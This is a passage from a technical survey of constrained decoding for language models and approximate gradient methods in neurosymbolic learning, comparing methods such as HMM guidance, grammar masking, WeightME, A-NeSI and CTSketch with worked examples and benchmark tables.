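Here V_t(z, s) is the chance of success after t tokens, and z′ and s′ are the possible next states. The last sum covers the tokens that move the automaton from s to s′. At the final position, the chance is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the others. As in the semantic probabilistic layer, the calculation multiplies two circuits that split their variables in the same way, since both separate each token from the rest of the text. In a deterministic automaton, each text follows a single path, so the sums count it once.

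The program fills in this table once per constraint, before generation begins. The time this takes is proportional to n × m × h², where n is the number of tokens in the text, m is the number of connections in the automaton, and h is the number of hidden states in the HMM. Ctrl-G's HMMs have 32,768 hidden states, so h² alone is about a billion.

GeLaTo and Ctrl-G both satisfied every constraint on CommonGen, a benchmark where each sentence must include three to five given concepts. Their BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human-written sentences, were 29.0 and 31.5, compared with 28.6 for the best search-based method. Zhang and colleagues also used Ctrl-G with a 7-billion-parameter model to insert passages into stories, with required phrases or a required length. With Ctrl-G, 79% of the insertions met the constraints and scored above 3 out of 5 for quality with human raters, compared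 with 24% for GPT-4 following written instructions. Without constraints, the two models scored almost the same for quality, so the difference came mainly from how reliably they met the constraints.

### What grammar masking leaves out

Most software for structured output, such as XGrammar and Outlines, uses a simpler method called masking. At each step it sets the probability of a token to zero if no valid text can follow, and rescales the rest. According to *GrammarRL* (2026), masking takes no account of how probable the valid continuations are. In the two-token example, "home" can follow both first tokens, so masking leaves their probabilities unchanged and then forces "home":

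| Text | Language model | Exact, given the rule | HMM guidance | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk home | 0.20 | 0.769 | 0.571 | 0.400 |
| sing home | 0.06 | 0.231 | 0.429 | 0.600 |
| walk softly | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sing softly | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Masking thus produces the less probable valid text more often. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a more extreme case. A grammar accepts strings of five binary digits, but a string that starts with 0 may contain only zeros, which leaves 17 valid strings. If the model assigns all strings the same probability, each valid string should have probability 1/17, but masking produces 00000 half the time.

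With real text, masking can delay the required words until they no longer fit. In *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, Sun and Meel (2026) required a keyword to appear on both sides of the word "and". With XGrammar's masking, the model wrote a complete sentence about an actress curling her hair, repeated "end" dozens of times, and added "and uses" just before the length limit. With HMM guidance, it wrote a single sentence ending "for her role and uses the style in the film".

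Masking can also fail to produce valid text. A model writing JSON, a common data format, may keep opening brackets until it runs out of tokens. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) fix this by also masking any token that would leave too few tokens to complete a valid text. On a function-calling benchmark in JSON, the share of valid outputs rose from about 95% to 100%. Generation with this masking took 10% longer than unconstrained generation, compared with 8% longer for ordinary masking.

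### Better estimates and corrections

An HMM's hidden state is its only link between the past and the future of a text. With 32,768 states, it can carry at most 15 bits of information. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* that changing "coach" to "employee" in "they fired the coach after just one" barely changed an HMM's predictions, although it should make "season" and "game" less likely. Their system, LTLA, uses the language model's internal representation of the text so far to set the probabilities of the hidden states. The HMM still computes the chance that the text will satisfy the constraint, so the guarantee remains. On CommonGen, LTLA had a BLEU score of 32.1, compared with 29.0 for a standard HMM.

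*TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) extends HMM guidance to attributes without a logical definition, such as style or safety. Yidou-Weng and colleagues used it to lower GPT-2's average toxicity score from 0.254 to 0.015, with only 14% more generation time. A standard HMM reached 0.016, so the better representation made little difference on toxicity.

Dang and colleagues instead correct the distribution with sequential Monte Carlo. The program writes several texts in parallel and gives each a weight that corrects for the difference between the guided probabilities and the language model's own. It repeatedly replaces low-weight texts with copies of high-weight ones. As the number of texts grows, the result approaches the language model's exact distribution over valid texts.

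With 16 parallel texts, function-calling accuracy was 71.6% with HMM guidance and 69.7% with ordinary masking. On a task that turns questions into database queries, the results depended on the correction:

| Method | 1 text | 4 texts | 8 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masking | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Masking within the length limit | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| HMM guidance | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

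Without correction, HMM guidance did worst. With eight texts, it was no better than masking within the length limit, and it makes generation 3 to 10 times slower than no constraint, depending on the size of the HMM. For strict formats like these, masking is the sensible first choice because it takes less compute.

### Constraints with very large automata

Some short rules need large deterministic automata. To check whether the tenth token from the end is a keyword, such an automaton must track which of the last ten tokens were keywords, which takes about 2^10 states. A nondeterministic automaton, which can have several possible next states, needs only about ten. However, a text can then follow several paths, and adding up the paths counts it more than once, as happens in a circuit that isn't deterministic.

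Sun and Meel avoid this by assigning each continuation to a single path. Their system, NFA-LM, then estimates the chance of success from samples. They tested it on 500 rules about keywords, with a limit of 256 seconds per text. These are the results for the small open model Gemma-4-E2B, with GPT-5.6 Luna following written instructions for comparison:

| Method | Constraint satisfied | Average time | Quality, from 1 to 4 |
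|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, instructions only | 61.2% | 1.9 s | 2.93 |
| Gemma, instructions only | 45.4% | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
| Gemma with XGrammar | 100% | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| Gemma with Ctrl-G | 43.4% | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
| Gemma with NFA-LM | 100% | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

Ctrl-G failed when it ran out of time or memory, and the quality scores cover only texts that satisfied the constraint. Sun and Meel attribute Ctrl-G's higher score to its exact calculation, but the largest error they measured in NFA-LM's estimates was 0.3%. More likely, Ctrl-G scored higher because it finished only the easier cases.

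NFA-LM's error bounds limit its distance from exact HMM guidance, not from the language model. For the distribution over whole texts, the bound is the text length times the error allowed in each estimate. At the experiment's settings this is 64 × 0.1 = 6.4, but the distance can never exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing there.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models fill in many positions at once, over several rounds. Within a round, the model computes each position's probabilities independently, so these probabilities can again serve as separate weights. Masking each position separately can still allow invalid text. For instance, "1." and ".1" are both valid numbers, but choosing the two characters independently can produce "..".

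In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, Dang and Ermon (2026) multiply these probabilities by an automaton and sample from the result, without an HMM. If the automaton is deterministic, the calculation is exact within each round but not over the whole generation process. Processing the text as a balanced tree instead of a chain reduced the extra time from 114% to 4%.

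With the 7-billion-parameter model Dream, accuracy on a set of function calls rose from 63.9% to 71.5% when the model always chose the most probable tokens, and from 22.3% to 69.0% when it sampled tokens at random. On 4×4 Sudoku, accuracy rose from 36.4% to 92.4%, although the automaton enforced only the output format and the digits already given. On database queries, accuracy rose only from 52.7% to 53.0%, even though the share of valid queries rose from 72.2% to 100%.

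## Estimating gradients without an exact circuit

When a formula is too hard to compile, researchers can compile a circuit that only approximates it or estimate the gradient without an exact circuit. Estimating is reasonable because gradient descent tolerates errors, and it already works with noisy gradients from small batches of examples.

Maene and colleagues asked how good such an estimate can be. They call an estimate ŷ of a derivative y an (ε, δ)-approximation if its relative error rarely exceeds ε:

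$$P\left(\left|\frac{y-\hat{y}}{y}\right| > \epsilon\right) \le \delta$$

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for example, the estimate is within 10% of the true value at least 95% of the time. Computing such an estimate is NP-hard. The proof adds a new variable t to the formula φ. The derivative of the probability of "φ and t" with respect to P(t) is the probability of φ, so a fast method for approximating derivatives would also approximate weighted model counts, a problem known to be NP-hard.

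Low variance can be misleading here, although researchers more often judge an estimator by its variance. Suppose a formula over 50 variables has one satisfying assignment and every output is 0.5. Each derivative then has magnitude 2^−49. An estimator that always returns 0 has no variance and a tiny squared error, but its relative error is 100% and the network can't learn anything from it.

### Sampling the network's outputs

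The simplest estimate of a formula's probability comes from drawing a value for every variable according to the network's outputs, checking the formula, and repeating. The share of samples that satisfy the formula approaches the WMC. An (ε, δ)-approximation needs a number of samples on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2}{\delta}\times\frac{1}{\mathrm{WMC}(\varphi)}$$

For 10% error and 95% confidence, the first part is about 370. The running formula, (a or b) and (not b or c), has probability 0.475, so it needs roughly 800 samples. With one satisfying assignment and all outputs at 0.5, each additional variable doubles the number of samples needed. Sudoku would need far too many samples to be practical. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) counts 6.67 × 10^21 valid 9×9 boards, out of 9^81 ways to fill the grid. If an untrained network gives every digit the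 same probability, a sampled board is valid with probability 3 × 10^−56.

The score function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, turns these samples into a gradient:

1. Draw a value for every variable from the network's outputs.
2. If the sample breaks the formula, it contributes 0 to every derivative.
3. If it satisfies the formula, it contributes 1/p for each true variable and −1/(1 − p) for each false one, where p is the variable's probability.
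4. Average the contributions over all samples.

In the running example, a sample satisfies the constraint and has b true with probability 0.025, and satisfies it and has b false with probability 0.45. The average for b is therefore 0.025/0.1 − 0.45/0.9 = −0.25, which is the exact derivative. Single samples are far off, however, because each contributes 10, −1.11 or 0.

*Differentiable Sampling of Categorical Distributions Using the CatLog-Derivative Trick* (2023) introduces IndeCateR, which reduces this noise for independent outputs. The derivative for a variable is the difference between two counts, one with the variable true and one with it false. To estimate the derivative for b, IndeCateR therefore samples only a and c, checks the formula once with b true and once with b false, and subtracts the second result from the first. Each sample then contributes 1, 0 or −1. The average is still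 −0.25, but the variance per sample falls from 2.99 to 0.44. Each variable needs two checks, so a formula with a thousand variables needs two thousand checks for each round of samples.

Neither estimator is biased, but both return zeros until a sample satisfies the formula.

### When a confident network makes sampling work

Sampling gets easier during training because the formula's probability rises. Maene and colleagues trained a network on sums of four-digit numbers with exact gradients and compared them at every step with gradients from the score function estimator. At first the sampled gradients were useless, because an untrained network satisfies a label such as 3916 in only about one sample in 25,000. After about 700 training steps, they closely matched the exact gradients. Once a network gives each of the eight correct digits a probability of 0.9, at least 43% of samples produce the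 right sum.

They prove a general version of this result. Suppose a few literals, including x, are enough to make the formula true. If the probability that they all hold exceeds the formula's probability with x false by a fixed margin, the derivative for x is at least as large as that margin, and sampling can estimate it in polynomial time. In the running formula, "a and not b" is enough. With P(a) = 0.95, P(b) = 0.05 and P(c) = 0.25, both literals hold with probability 0.90, while the formula has probability 0.01 when a is false, so the derivative for a is easy to estimate. The derivative for c is only 0.05 and takes more samples to estimate, but c has little effect on the formula's probability at that point.

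On large problems, a network trained with sampled gradients may never get that far. If a formula has only one satisfying assignment, each variable on the wrong side of 0.5 at least halves the probability of sampling that assignment. If 30 of 1,000 variables (3%) are on the wrong side, the probability is below one in a billion, however confident the network is about the rest. In this worst case, the number of wrong variables that sampling can tolerate stays fixed as the formula grows. Labels for some of the concepts don't fully solve the problem, since almost all variables would still have to be right.

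### WeightME: sampling satisfying assignments

Maene and colleagues' own estimator, WeightME, avoids wasted samples by drawing only satisfying assignments, each with a probability proportional to its weight:

$$\frac{\partial \log \mathrm{WMC}(\varphi)}{\partial p} = \mathbb{E}_{M}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}(x \in M)}{p} - \frac{\mathbb{1}(x \notin M)}{1-p}\right]$$

Here M is a sampled satisfying assignment, and 𝟙 is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit is p − P(x | φ), so it is enough to estimate P(x | φ) by the share of samples in which x is true.

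The number of samples needed depends on the gap between p and P(x | φ), not on the formula's size or probability. For 10% error and 95% confidence in the running example, the bound is about 820 samples for a, whose gap is 0.474, and about 82,000 for b, whose gap is 0.047. Smaller gradients therefore need more samples for the same relative accuracy.

The remaining difficulty is drawing the samples, which is as hard as counting if done exactly. Approximate samplers use random hash functions to divide the assignments into small groups, then call a SAT solver, a program that searches for satisfying assignments, to find those in one group. The number of calls grows only logarithmically with the number of variables. Each call can still take exponential time in the worst case, but Marra and colleagues note that SAT solvers can in practice handle some problems with millions of variables. An error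 guarantee for the sampler also provides one for the gradient.

### Testing the approximations

Maene and colleagues compared these estimators with biased ones that take less compute, using formulas from three Model Counting Competitions and the traffic rules of the ROAD-R driving dataset. The outputs started near 0.5, as in an untrained network, and the exact gradients were computed with D4. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the estimated and exact gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A dash means at least one formula took more than five minutes.

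| Method | 2021 (120 formulas) | 2022 (93) | 2023 (61) | ROAD-R (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightME, 100 samples | 0.784 | 0.721 | 0.821 | 0.955 |
| Satisfying assignments sampled uniformly | – | 0.578 | – | 0.946 |
| Product fuzzy logic | 0.643 | 0.592 | 0.537 | 0.918 |
| Gumbel-Softmax | 0.584 | 0.501 | 0.510 | 0.897 |
| 100 partial assignments chosen to cover the most probability | – | – | – | 0.691 |
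| Straight-through estimator | 0.195 | 0.167 | 0.309 | 0.537 |
| Gödel fuzzy logic | 0.092 | 0.107 | 0.103 | 0.191 |
| Score function, 10,000 samples | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.006 |

Gumbel-Softmax replaces each true-or-false sample with a value between true and false, so that gradients can pass through it. Like product fuzzy logic, it requires little computation and gives gradients that point in roughly the right direction. The score function estimator gives correct gradients on average, but it almost never drew a sample that satisfied the constraint.

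WeightME achieved its lead using CMSGen, a sampler that passes statistical tests but has no proven error bound, so the tested version lacks the theorem's guarantee. Existing solvers could also handle the test formulas exactly, and none of the approximate solvers fully matched D4's speed on them. The results therefore show that WeightME is accurate, but not how it performs on formulas that can't be compiled, where a system would need it.

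A second experiment tested whether the approximate methods could make a formula true by gradient descent. It used 33 easier competition formulas with fewer than 1,000 variables, which exact solvers can handle easily. None of the methods succeeded consistently within 10,000 steps, even when 90% of the variables started on the correct side, although this helped. Competition formulas may be harder to satisfy than the rules in a typical perception task, where product fuzzy logic sometimes matches exact probability. Still, the experiment shows that a gradient pointing roughly the right way at the start may not lead to a solution.

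### Training on estimated targets

WeightME works because training needs only the target P(x | φ) for each output. Any program that estimates these targets can replace the circuit, even if it isn't differentiable. Marra and colleagues list the belief that the symbolic part must be differentiable as one of the field's misconceptions. In *EM-NeSy*, Seibt, De Raedt and Marra (2026) compute the targets with whatever inference method suits the problem, treat them as fixed labels, and backpropagate only through the network. They prove that exact targets give the same gradient as a circuit.

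With approximate targets, the result depends on the approximation. Keeping only the samples that satisfy the formula has the same problem as the score function estimator. Seibt and colleagues therefore also tried weighting every sample by the share of constraints it satisfies. A Sudoku board that satisfies the constraints on 800 of its 810 pairs of cells has a weight of 0.99 instead of 0. This provides a training signal from the start, but the targets are no longer those of the original formula.

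One test used Warcraft maps, where the network estimates how hard each tile is to cross and an ordinary algorithm finds the easiest path. The method found the correct path on 98.8% of 12×12 maps after seven minutes of training. On 30×30 maps, accuracy averaged 69.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 points between runs. The method judged whether 9×9 Sudoku boards were valid with 53.3% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

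### A-NeSI: a network that predicts the count

A-NeSI replaces the circuit with a second neural network. van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues (2022), in *A-NeSI*, train this prediction network on simulated data. For MNIST addition, a training step goes as follows:

1. Draw made-up digit probabilities for every image from a prior distribution.
2. Draw digits according to those probabilities and add them with an ordinary program.
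3. Train the prediction network to give the resulting sum a higher probability when its input is the made-up probabilities.
4. Run the digit network on real images, feed its outputs to the prediction network, and backpropagate the loss for the labeled sum through both, updating only the digit network.

The prediction network learns from many simulated draws how likely each sum is, which requires no weighted model count. It predicts the sum one digit at a time, so for two 15-digit numbers it needs 152 outputs instead of almost 2 × 10^15, one for each possible sum.

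The made-up probabilities are essential because the digit network's real outputs are all nearly uniform at the start of training, and a prediction network trained on them learns to ignore its input. With 15 digits, accuracy was 75.9% with the made-up probabilities and 0.03% without them. The 75.9% comes from reading the digits and adding them with the ordinary program. When the prediction network did the addition itself, accuracy was 54.7%, so it provided useful gradients even though it had not fully learned to add.

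Exact methods can do long addition column by column, so the task doesn't prove that approximation is necessary. In experiments by Seibt and colleagues, one such method reached 72.8% on 15 digits in eight minutes, while A-NeSI reached 55.9% in 58 minutes.

Sudoku and the Warcraft maps are better tests. A-NeSI classified 62% of 9×9 boards correctly, where guessing gives 50%. It found 94.6% of the lowest-weight paths on 12×12 maps but only 17.1% on 30×30 maps. Van Krieken and colleagues then combined A-NeSI's gradients, which are biased but add no sampling noise, with those from a version of the score function estimator, which are unbiased but noisy. The combination reached 99.0% on the small maps and 67.6% on the large ones, where six of ten runs exceeded 93% and the rest stayed near 25%.

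A-NeSI makes each evaluation fast regardless of how hard exact counting is, but it provides no bound on the error. The prediction network can be wrong wherever the simulated probabilities differ from the real ones. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) calls the need for a prior "a significant limitation" and notes that A-NeSI was evaluated only on particular neurosymbolic problems, not on common counting benchmarks.

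### Straight-through estimators: rounding with a substitute slope

A straight-through estimator rounds the outputs before checking a rule, but backpropagates as if the rounding step had slope 1 instead of 0:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}\,\frac{\partial b}{\partial p} \;\approx\; \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

Here b is the rounded value of the output p. *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators* (Yang, Lee and Park, 2022) applies this to a CNF formula, using a loss with three parts. If the known facts leave only one way to satisfy a clause, the first part pushes strongly toward it. The second pushes every literal in an unsatisfied clause toward true. The third reinforces the current values in clauses that are already satisfied.

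One of the paper's examples, with the variables renamed, has the clauses (not u or not v or w) and (not u or v). The variable u is labeled true, and the network gives v a probability of 0.1 and w a probability of 0.9. Rounding makes v false and w true, which breaks the second clause. Since u is true, v must be true, so the first part contributes −1 to the gradient for v. The second part adds −0.5 and the third adds 0.5, which cancel. For w, the third part contributes −0.5. The next step therefore raises both outputs.

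These operations are simple matrix calculations that a graphics processor can run on many examples at once. One pass over the training data for single-digit addition took 22 seconds, compared with 292 for NeurASP and 2,565 for DeepProbLog, and digit accuracy was within a percentage point of both. DeepProbLog was slower partly because it again built new circuits for every example.

The straight-through method also works on Sudoku, whose rules take 8,991 clauses to express. Yang and colleagues trained a network on puzzles given as text, without their solutions. When the network filled in one cell at a time, starting with the most certain, it solved 93.7% of test puzzles. The same network trained with NeurASP solved 66.5% and took 16 times as long to train. On harder puzzles with 17 to 34 given digits, the network trained with the straight-through method solved 27.4%.

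The loss is 0 exactly when the rounded outputs satisfy the formula, which isn't true of semantic loss. However, this loss no longer measures a probability. Outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 receive the same gradient, and equivalent formulas can produce different gradients because the loss counts clauses. Training can also be unstable. On a task about whether a digit appears among five images, the standard version reached 95% digit accuracy. A variant that rounded raw scores instead of probabilities averaged 51%, with a standard deviation of 25 points.

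### Guided logical inference: searching without the full formula

In a probabilistic logic program, even writing down the formula for a query can take too much memory. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (Valentin, Werner and colleagues, 2025) presents DPNL, an algorithm that skips this step. DPNL assigns the network's variables one by one, as a top-down compiler does. After each step it calls an "oracle", a procedure that checks whether all completions of the assignment give the desired result or none do. DPNL counts the whole branch if all do, drops it if none do, and continues branching if the oracle cannot yet determine either.

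Suppose two three-digit numbers add up to 532. If the search assigns 5 and 6 to the last digits, the sum must end in 1, so one oracle call rules out all 10,000 ways to fill in the other four digits. A simple oracle can run the ordinary addition program and report "too early" whenever the program tries to read a digit that has no value yet. Stronger oracles use a logic solver, which rules out more branches but takes longer per call.

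If the search runs to the end, the probability is exact, and so is its gradient. ApproxDPNL stops early and returns a lower and an upper bound. In the running formula, suppose it branches on b and first explores the case in which b is false:

| Branch | Probability | Oracle's answer | Bounds afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | too early | 0 to 1 |
| b false, a true | 0.45 | formula holds | 0.45 to 1 |
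| b false, a false | 0.45 | formula fails | 0.45 to 0.55 |

The midpoint, 0.5, is within 0.05 of the true probability, whatever happens in the unexplored branch. Valentin and colleagues compared several systems on MNIST addition after a single pass over the training data:

| Method | Accuracy, 3 digits | Seconds per example | Accuracy, 4 digits | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPNL, exact | 87.9% | 0.108 | 82.6% | 1.249 |
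| ApproxDPNL, 0.05-second limit | 86.2% | 0.051 | 83.5% | 0.054 |
| A-NeSI, best variant at 4 digits | 77.1% | 0.022 | 65.8% | 0.027 |
| Scallop, most probable proofs only | 75.2% | 0.952 | timed out | timed out |
| DeepProbLog | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out |

A-NeSI had reached about 92% on four digits with its developers' training settings, so the table mainly compares how well the methods learn from one pass. DPNL's time also grows more than tenfold with each digit. It explores branches with the same carry separately, whereas a column-by-column circuit can share them. In *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), a solver-based oracle scaled better than the simple one, and the algorithm handled sums of seven or more digits on which ProbLog timed out.

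ApproxDPNL bounds the probability, not its gradient, and a close estimate of the probability can have a poor gradient. In the example above, differentiating the midpoint gives the correct derivative with respect to a, 0.9, but gives 0 for b and c, whose correct derivatives are −0.25 and 0.1. The bounds are more directly useful after training, for estimating how likely the system's output is to satisfy a rule.

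## Compiling approximate circuits

A system can also keep the circuit and accept that it is slightly wrong. It can evaluate, differentiate and reuse an approximate circuit just like an exact one. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* sorts such methods by where the error enters. It splits a formula into factors joined by "and", such as the clauses of a CNF formula or the rule that two Sudoku cells must differ. Bottom-up compilation then has three steps:

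1. The compiler builds a circuit for each factor. To save space, it can use a smaller circuit that only approximates the factor.
2. It multiplies the circuits two at a time. It can compress each product before the next multiplication.
3. If several circuits remain when time or memory runs out, the system evaluates each one separately and multiplies the results, as if the factors were independent.

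An exact compiler takes the first two steps without compression and ends with a single circuit, so it doesn't need the third.

### Treating factors as independent

In the running formula, multiplying the probabilities of the two clauses gives 0.55 × 0.925 = 0.509 instead of 0.475, the same error that product fuzzy logic makes. Both figures assume that the network's outputs are independent, but 0.509 also assumes that the clauses are independent.

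The error has no general limit, and it depends on how the formula is written. On a 4×4 Sudoku board, 56 pairs of cells must differ, and two random digits from 1 to 4 differ with probability 3/4. Treating the 56 rules as independent gives an estimate of 4^16 × (3/4)^56 ≈ 433 valid boards, not far from the true 288. But SDD compilers need true-or-false variables, so the same rules take 64 variables and 336 clauses, and the estimate falls to 7 × 10^−22 boards.

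### Semantic Strengthening: joining the most dependent factors

A compiler that can afford only some of the multiplications should choose the ones that matter most. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *Semantic Strengthening of Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, choose by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether one factor holds reveals about another:

$$I = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

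Here x and y each record whether one of the two factors holds. In the running formula, both clauses hold with probability 0.475, only the first with probability 0.075, and only the second with probability 0.45. They can't both fail, because one fails only when b is false and the other only when b is true. The mutual information is 0.047; it would be 0 if the factors were independent.

Training starts with all factors separate and continues as follows:

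1. After a set number of passes through the data, the program pauses and computes the mutual information of every pair of factors that share a variable, averaged over training examples.
2. It conjoins the pairs with the highest values. If the chosen pairs overlap, it joins the whole group.
3. Training resumes, and the program repeats these steps until it has used up its computing budget.

All the circuits follow the same vtree, so the program can conjoin any two of them efficiently. Joining factors also removes conflicts between their gradients. For example, when a Sudoku row and column are separate factors, the row's gradient may push their shared cell toward 3 while the column's pushes it toward 4.

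Ahmed and colleagues tested the method on Warcraft routes, pairing neighboring digits in a 10×10 grid with the lowest total weight, and Sudoku puzzles with ten missing entries. The table gives the share of outputs that were entirely correct, then the share that were valid; the two are the same for Sudoku.

| Task | Plain network | All factors independent | Semantic Strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|
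| Warcraft routes | 44.8%, 56.9% | 50.4%, 63.2% | 61.2%, 72.7% |
| Digit pairing | 9.3%, 10.0% | 12.7%, 12.9% | 15.5%, 18.4% |
| Sudoku | 16.8% | 22.1% | 28.0% |

The gains took little computation, at most 3 seconds per training iteration on the first two tasks and 7 on Sudoku. The same Sudoku scores, 16.8% and 22.1%, appear in the pseudo-semantic loss experiments for a network with independent outputs, but there the second is attributed to semantic loss. No known compiler can handle the full 9×9 rules, so that baseline probably also treated the factors as independent.

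### Lower and upper bounds from an unfinished search

Top-down compilers, which don't multiply factors, can stop early. *Parameter Learning using Approximate Model Counting* (Dierckx, Dubray and Nijssen, 2024) describes a compiler that stops branching wherever the rest of the formula has no learnable weights and inserts an approximate probability as a constant. If each constant has a relative error of at most ε, the magnitude of a derivative exceeds the exact magnitude by at most ε(3/4 + ε/2).

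Looser approximations allowed training on more of the hard formulas, but beyond a point this didn't reduce the error further. On Munin, a medical Bayesian network, training on 80% of the examples with ε = 0.5 lowered the average test error from 0.16 to 0.10, and training on all of them with ε = 0.8 lowered it from 0.17 to 0.11. The experiment simulated the approximation by adding random errors to exact probabilities, so it doesn't show how much time approximating would save. The method also needs parts of the formula to have fixed weights, which is rare when a neural network supplies nearly all the weights.

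Their next method works without fixed weights. *Learning from Logical Constraints with Lower- and Upper-Bound Arithmetic Circuits* (Dierckx, Dubray and Nijssen, 2025) builds two circuits from one unfinished search. The lower-bound circuit adds up the probabilities of the satisfying assignments found so far. The upper-bound circuit adds up the probabilities of the failing ones and subtracts the total from 1.

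One of the paper's examples, with the variables renamed, is (not u or w) and (v or w), where P(u) = 0.99, P(v) = 0.5 and P(w) = 0.65. Suppose the search stops after these branches:

| Branch | What remains | Satisfying weight | Failing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| u true | w must be true | 0.99 × 0.65 = 0.6435 | 0.99 × 0.35 = 0.3465 |
| u false, v true | nothing | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 | 0 |
| u false, v false | not explored | unknown | unknown |

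The lower bound is 0.6485 and the upper bound is 1 − 0.3465 = 0.6535, so both are very close to the exact probability, 0.65175. The derivatives with respect to P(u) are much further apart:

| | Lower bound | Upper bound | Mean of the two | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6485 | 0.6535 | 0.6510 | 0.65175 |
| Derivative for u | 0.15 | −0.35 | −0.10 | −0.175 |

Training on the lower bound alone would move P(u) in the wrong direction, although the bound is off by less than 0.004. The mean has the right sign. Averaging the two derivatives is the same as differentiating the midpoint, as in the ApproxDPNL example, but Dierckx and colleagues also prove limits on the exact derivative. If L and U are the two bounds and p is the variable's probability, then

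$$(1-p)\frac{\partial L}{\partial p} + p\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial p} - (U-L) \;\le\; \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{WMC}}{\partial p} \;\le\; p\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial p} + (1-p)\frac{\partial U}{\partial p} + (U-L)$$

In the example, these limits are −0.35 and 0.15. The interval includes 0, so it doesn't determine the sign of the derivative.

The researchers modified a model counter called Schlandals to build the circuits. It stores the variable chosen at each branch, the remaining formulas and the variables whose values were forced. After the search stops, a program constructs both circuits from this record. For most formulas this added almost no time, and for a few it added up to 40%. Schlandals can also explore the assignments with the highest weights first, which narrows the gap between the bounds sooner. In training, each circuit counts as a separate example with the same target.

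The researchers tested the method by learning the parameters of three Bayesian networks from known probabilities. These are the average errors on test queries for two of the three compilation limits per query:

| Bayesian network | Compilation limit | Lower bound | Upper bound | Both | Exact circuits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munin | 5 s | 0.125 | 0.112 | 0.127 | 0.096 |
| Munin | 150 s | 0.025 | 0.078 | 0.072 | 0.096 |
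| Pigs | 5 s | 0.054 | 0.083 | 0.017 | 0.044 |
| Pigs | 150 s | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.044 |
| Water | 5 s | 0.0009 | 0.0179 | 0.0007 | 0.0473 |
| Water | 150 s | 0.0083 | 0.0049 | 0.0047 | 0.0473 |

The last column doesn't depend on the limit shown. Exact training had ten minutes per query and left out every query that took longer, which explains its poor results. Using both bounds gave the lowest error on Pigs and Water, but on Munin the lower bound alone was much better after 150 seconds of compilation. Lack of time may explain part of the difference, because training with both bounds reached its one-hour limit on Munin, while training with the lower bound alone finished. The lower bound's gradients on Munin were also closer to the exact ones at the start of training.

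These experiments did not include a neural network. AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, lists tests in complete neurosymbolic systems as future work and notes that the bounds can be loose. But the gap between the two circuits shows how good the approximation is during training. If the gap grows as the weights change, the system can recompile, though this was rarely necessary on Munin.

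### CTSketch: compressing the parts of a program

*CTSketch* (Choi, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2025) approximates the factors themselves. A user divides a program into a tree of small sub-programs, and CTSketch writes each one as a table of its outputs for all possible inputs. To add four digits, for example, one layer adds two pairs of digits and the next adds the two results. CTSketch then compresses each table into a product of smaller ones. The rank, which is the size of the dimension connecting the smaller tables, controls how much detail they keep.

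Addition compresses very well. The table for a + b has rank 2, because a + b = a × 1 + 1 × b. The last table in a sum of 1,024 digits has 4,609 rows and 4,609 columns, and a rank-2 approximation still reproduces it almost perfectly.

For sums, CTSketch multiplies the compressed table by the digit probabilities to get the expected sum, which is 9 for two digits before training. It then passes the next layer a simple distribution around this value instead of the full distribution. The last layer compares its expected value directly with the label, so the loss is not based on the weighted model count. Choi and colleagues prove an error bound, but it applies to a calculation that fully reconstructs the tables, which CTSketch avoids in practice.

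They trained networks on 5,000 sums of handwritten digits of each length. These are the shares of test sums that were correct:

| Method | 16 digits | 64 digits | 256 digits | 1,024 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTSketch | 83.8% | 47.1% | 7.8% | 2.7% |
| IndeCateR | 83.0% | 44.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| A-NeSI | 17.1% | 10.4% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| 99% accuracy per digit, no canceling errors | 85.2% | 52.6% | 7.6% | 0.003% |

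On sums of 1,024 digits, the network trained with CTSketch classified 93.7% of individual digits correctly, compared with 17.9% for A-NeSI. An accuracy of 93.7% still leaves about 65 wrong digits per sum, so the few sums CTSketch gets right must come from errors that cancel out.

CTSketch was also fast. On additions of two 15-digit numbers, a pass through the training data took 1.7 seconds. DeepSoftLog, a logic programming system that was slightly more accurate (77.1% against 74.8%), took over 20 minutes.

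The user has to divide the program into sub-programs by hand, which may be impossible for some tasks. The shape of the tree also affects accuracy. If the branches share no digits, their results are independent, and multiplying them adds no error. Sudoku has no such division, because each cell takes part in many comparisons, but CTSketch still treats the 810 comparisons on a 9×9 board as independent. It judged whether boards were valid with 92.5% accuracy, about the same as A-NeSI in that experiment.

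### Constraints as tensor trains

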